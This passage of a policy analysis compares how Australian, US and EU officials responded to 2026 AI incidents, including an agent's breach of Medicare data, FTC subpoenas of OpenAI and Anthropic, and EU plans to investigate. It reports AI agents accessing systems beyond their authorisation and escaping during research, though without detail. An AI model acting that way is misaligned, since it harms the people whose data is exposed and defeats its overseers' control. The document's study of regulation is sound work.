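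One proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) describes as a change to criminal law aimed at companies that fail to stop harmful conduct. Hacking laws generally require a person who intended to gain access, and in this incident there was none. Since 2024 Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty when someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that. Such a rule for AI would treat the agent rather like an employee. As in Hart and Honoré's exception for the person who leaves the door unlocked, prosecutors would have to prove only that the company had been careless about controlling the agent, not that the agent intended anything.

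In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC began its inquiry in the summer under existing powers, so, like the FDA in 1982, it did not have to wait for Congress. But consumer protection law does not suit these incidents well, because an Australian agency that never bought anything from OpenAI is not a deceived customer.

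Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI law exempts research, and that the companies' agents escaped during research. If they are right, the law would cover a model once it is on sale but not during testing, when several of these incidents happened.

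| Event | Officials' main target | First formal step | New binding rule by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach by an agent | OpenAI | 18 recommendations after about seven weeks | None, with a law due in 2027 |
| Other agent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic | Both developers | US subpoenas within months | None |
| Chinese spying with Claude | China and weak defences | Congressional hearing after five weeks | None |
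| Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI's silence | Canadian bill after four months | None, with the bill in committee |
| Sexual images made with Grok | The tool | Change to EU law after about six months | EU ban on "nudification" apps |

Counting from the day the public found out, officials responded to the agent incidents about as fast as they did to misuse, but the targets of their response differed more. Officials in three jurisdictions turned to the developers, because there was no gunman or foreign government to pursue. Congress had thanked Anthropic for reporting the Chinese spies, but a year later American officials were demanding its executives' testimony, even though much of what they knew had again come from the companies' own disclosures. No government has tried to ban AI agents, which have too many ordinary uses, and none has reacted as Germany did after Fukushima, when it decided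 to phase out nuclear power.

The response in Australia was slower, counting from the harm. The town knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooting within minutes, but Australians learned about the Medicare breach three months late, and only because OpenAI searched its past records and told the government. A reporting deadline would shorten the last part of such a delay, but not the first eight weeks, when OpenAI had apparently not yet found the breach. The threat of criminal charges could also discourage companies from looking, much as in the SolarWinds and Tumbler Ridge cases. Australia's law would therefore need to make companies search for such incidents as well as report them.
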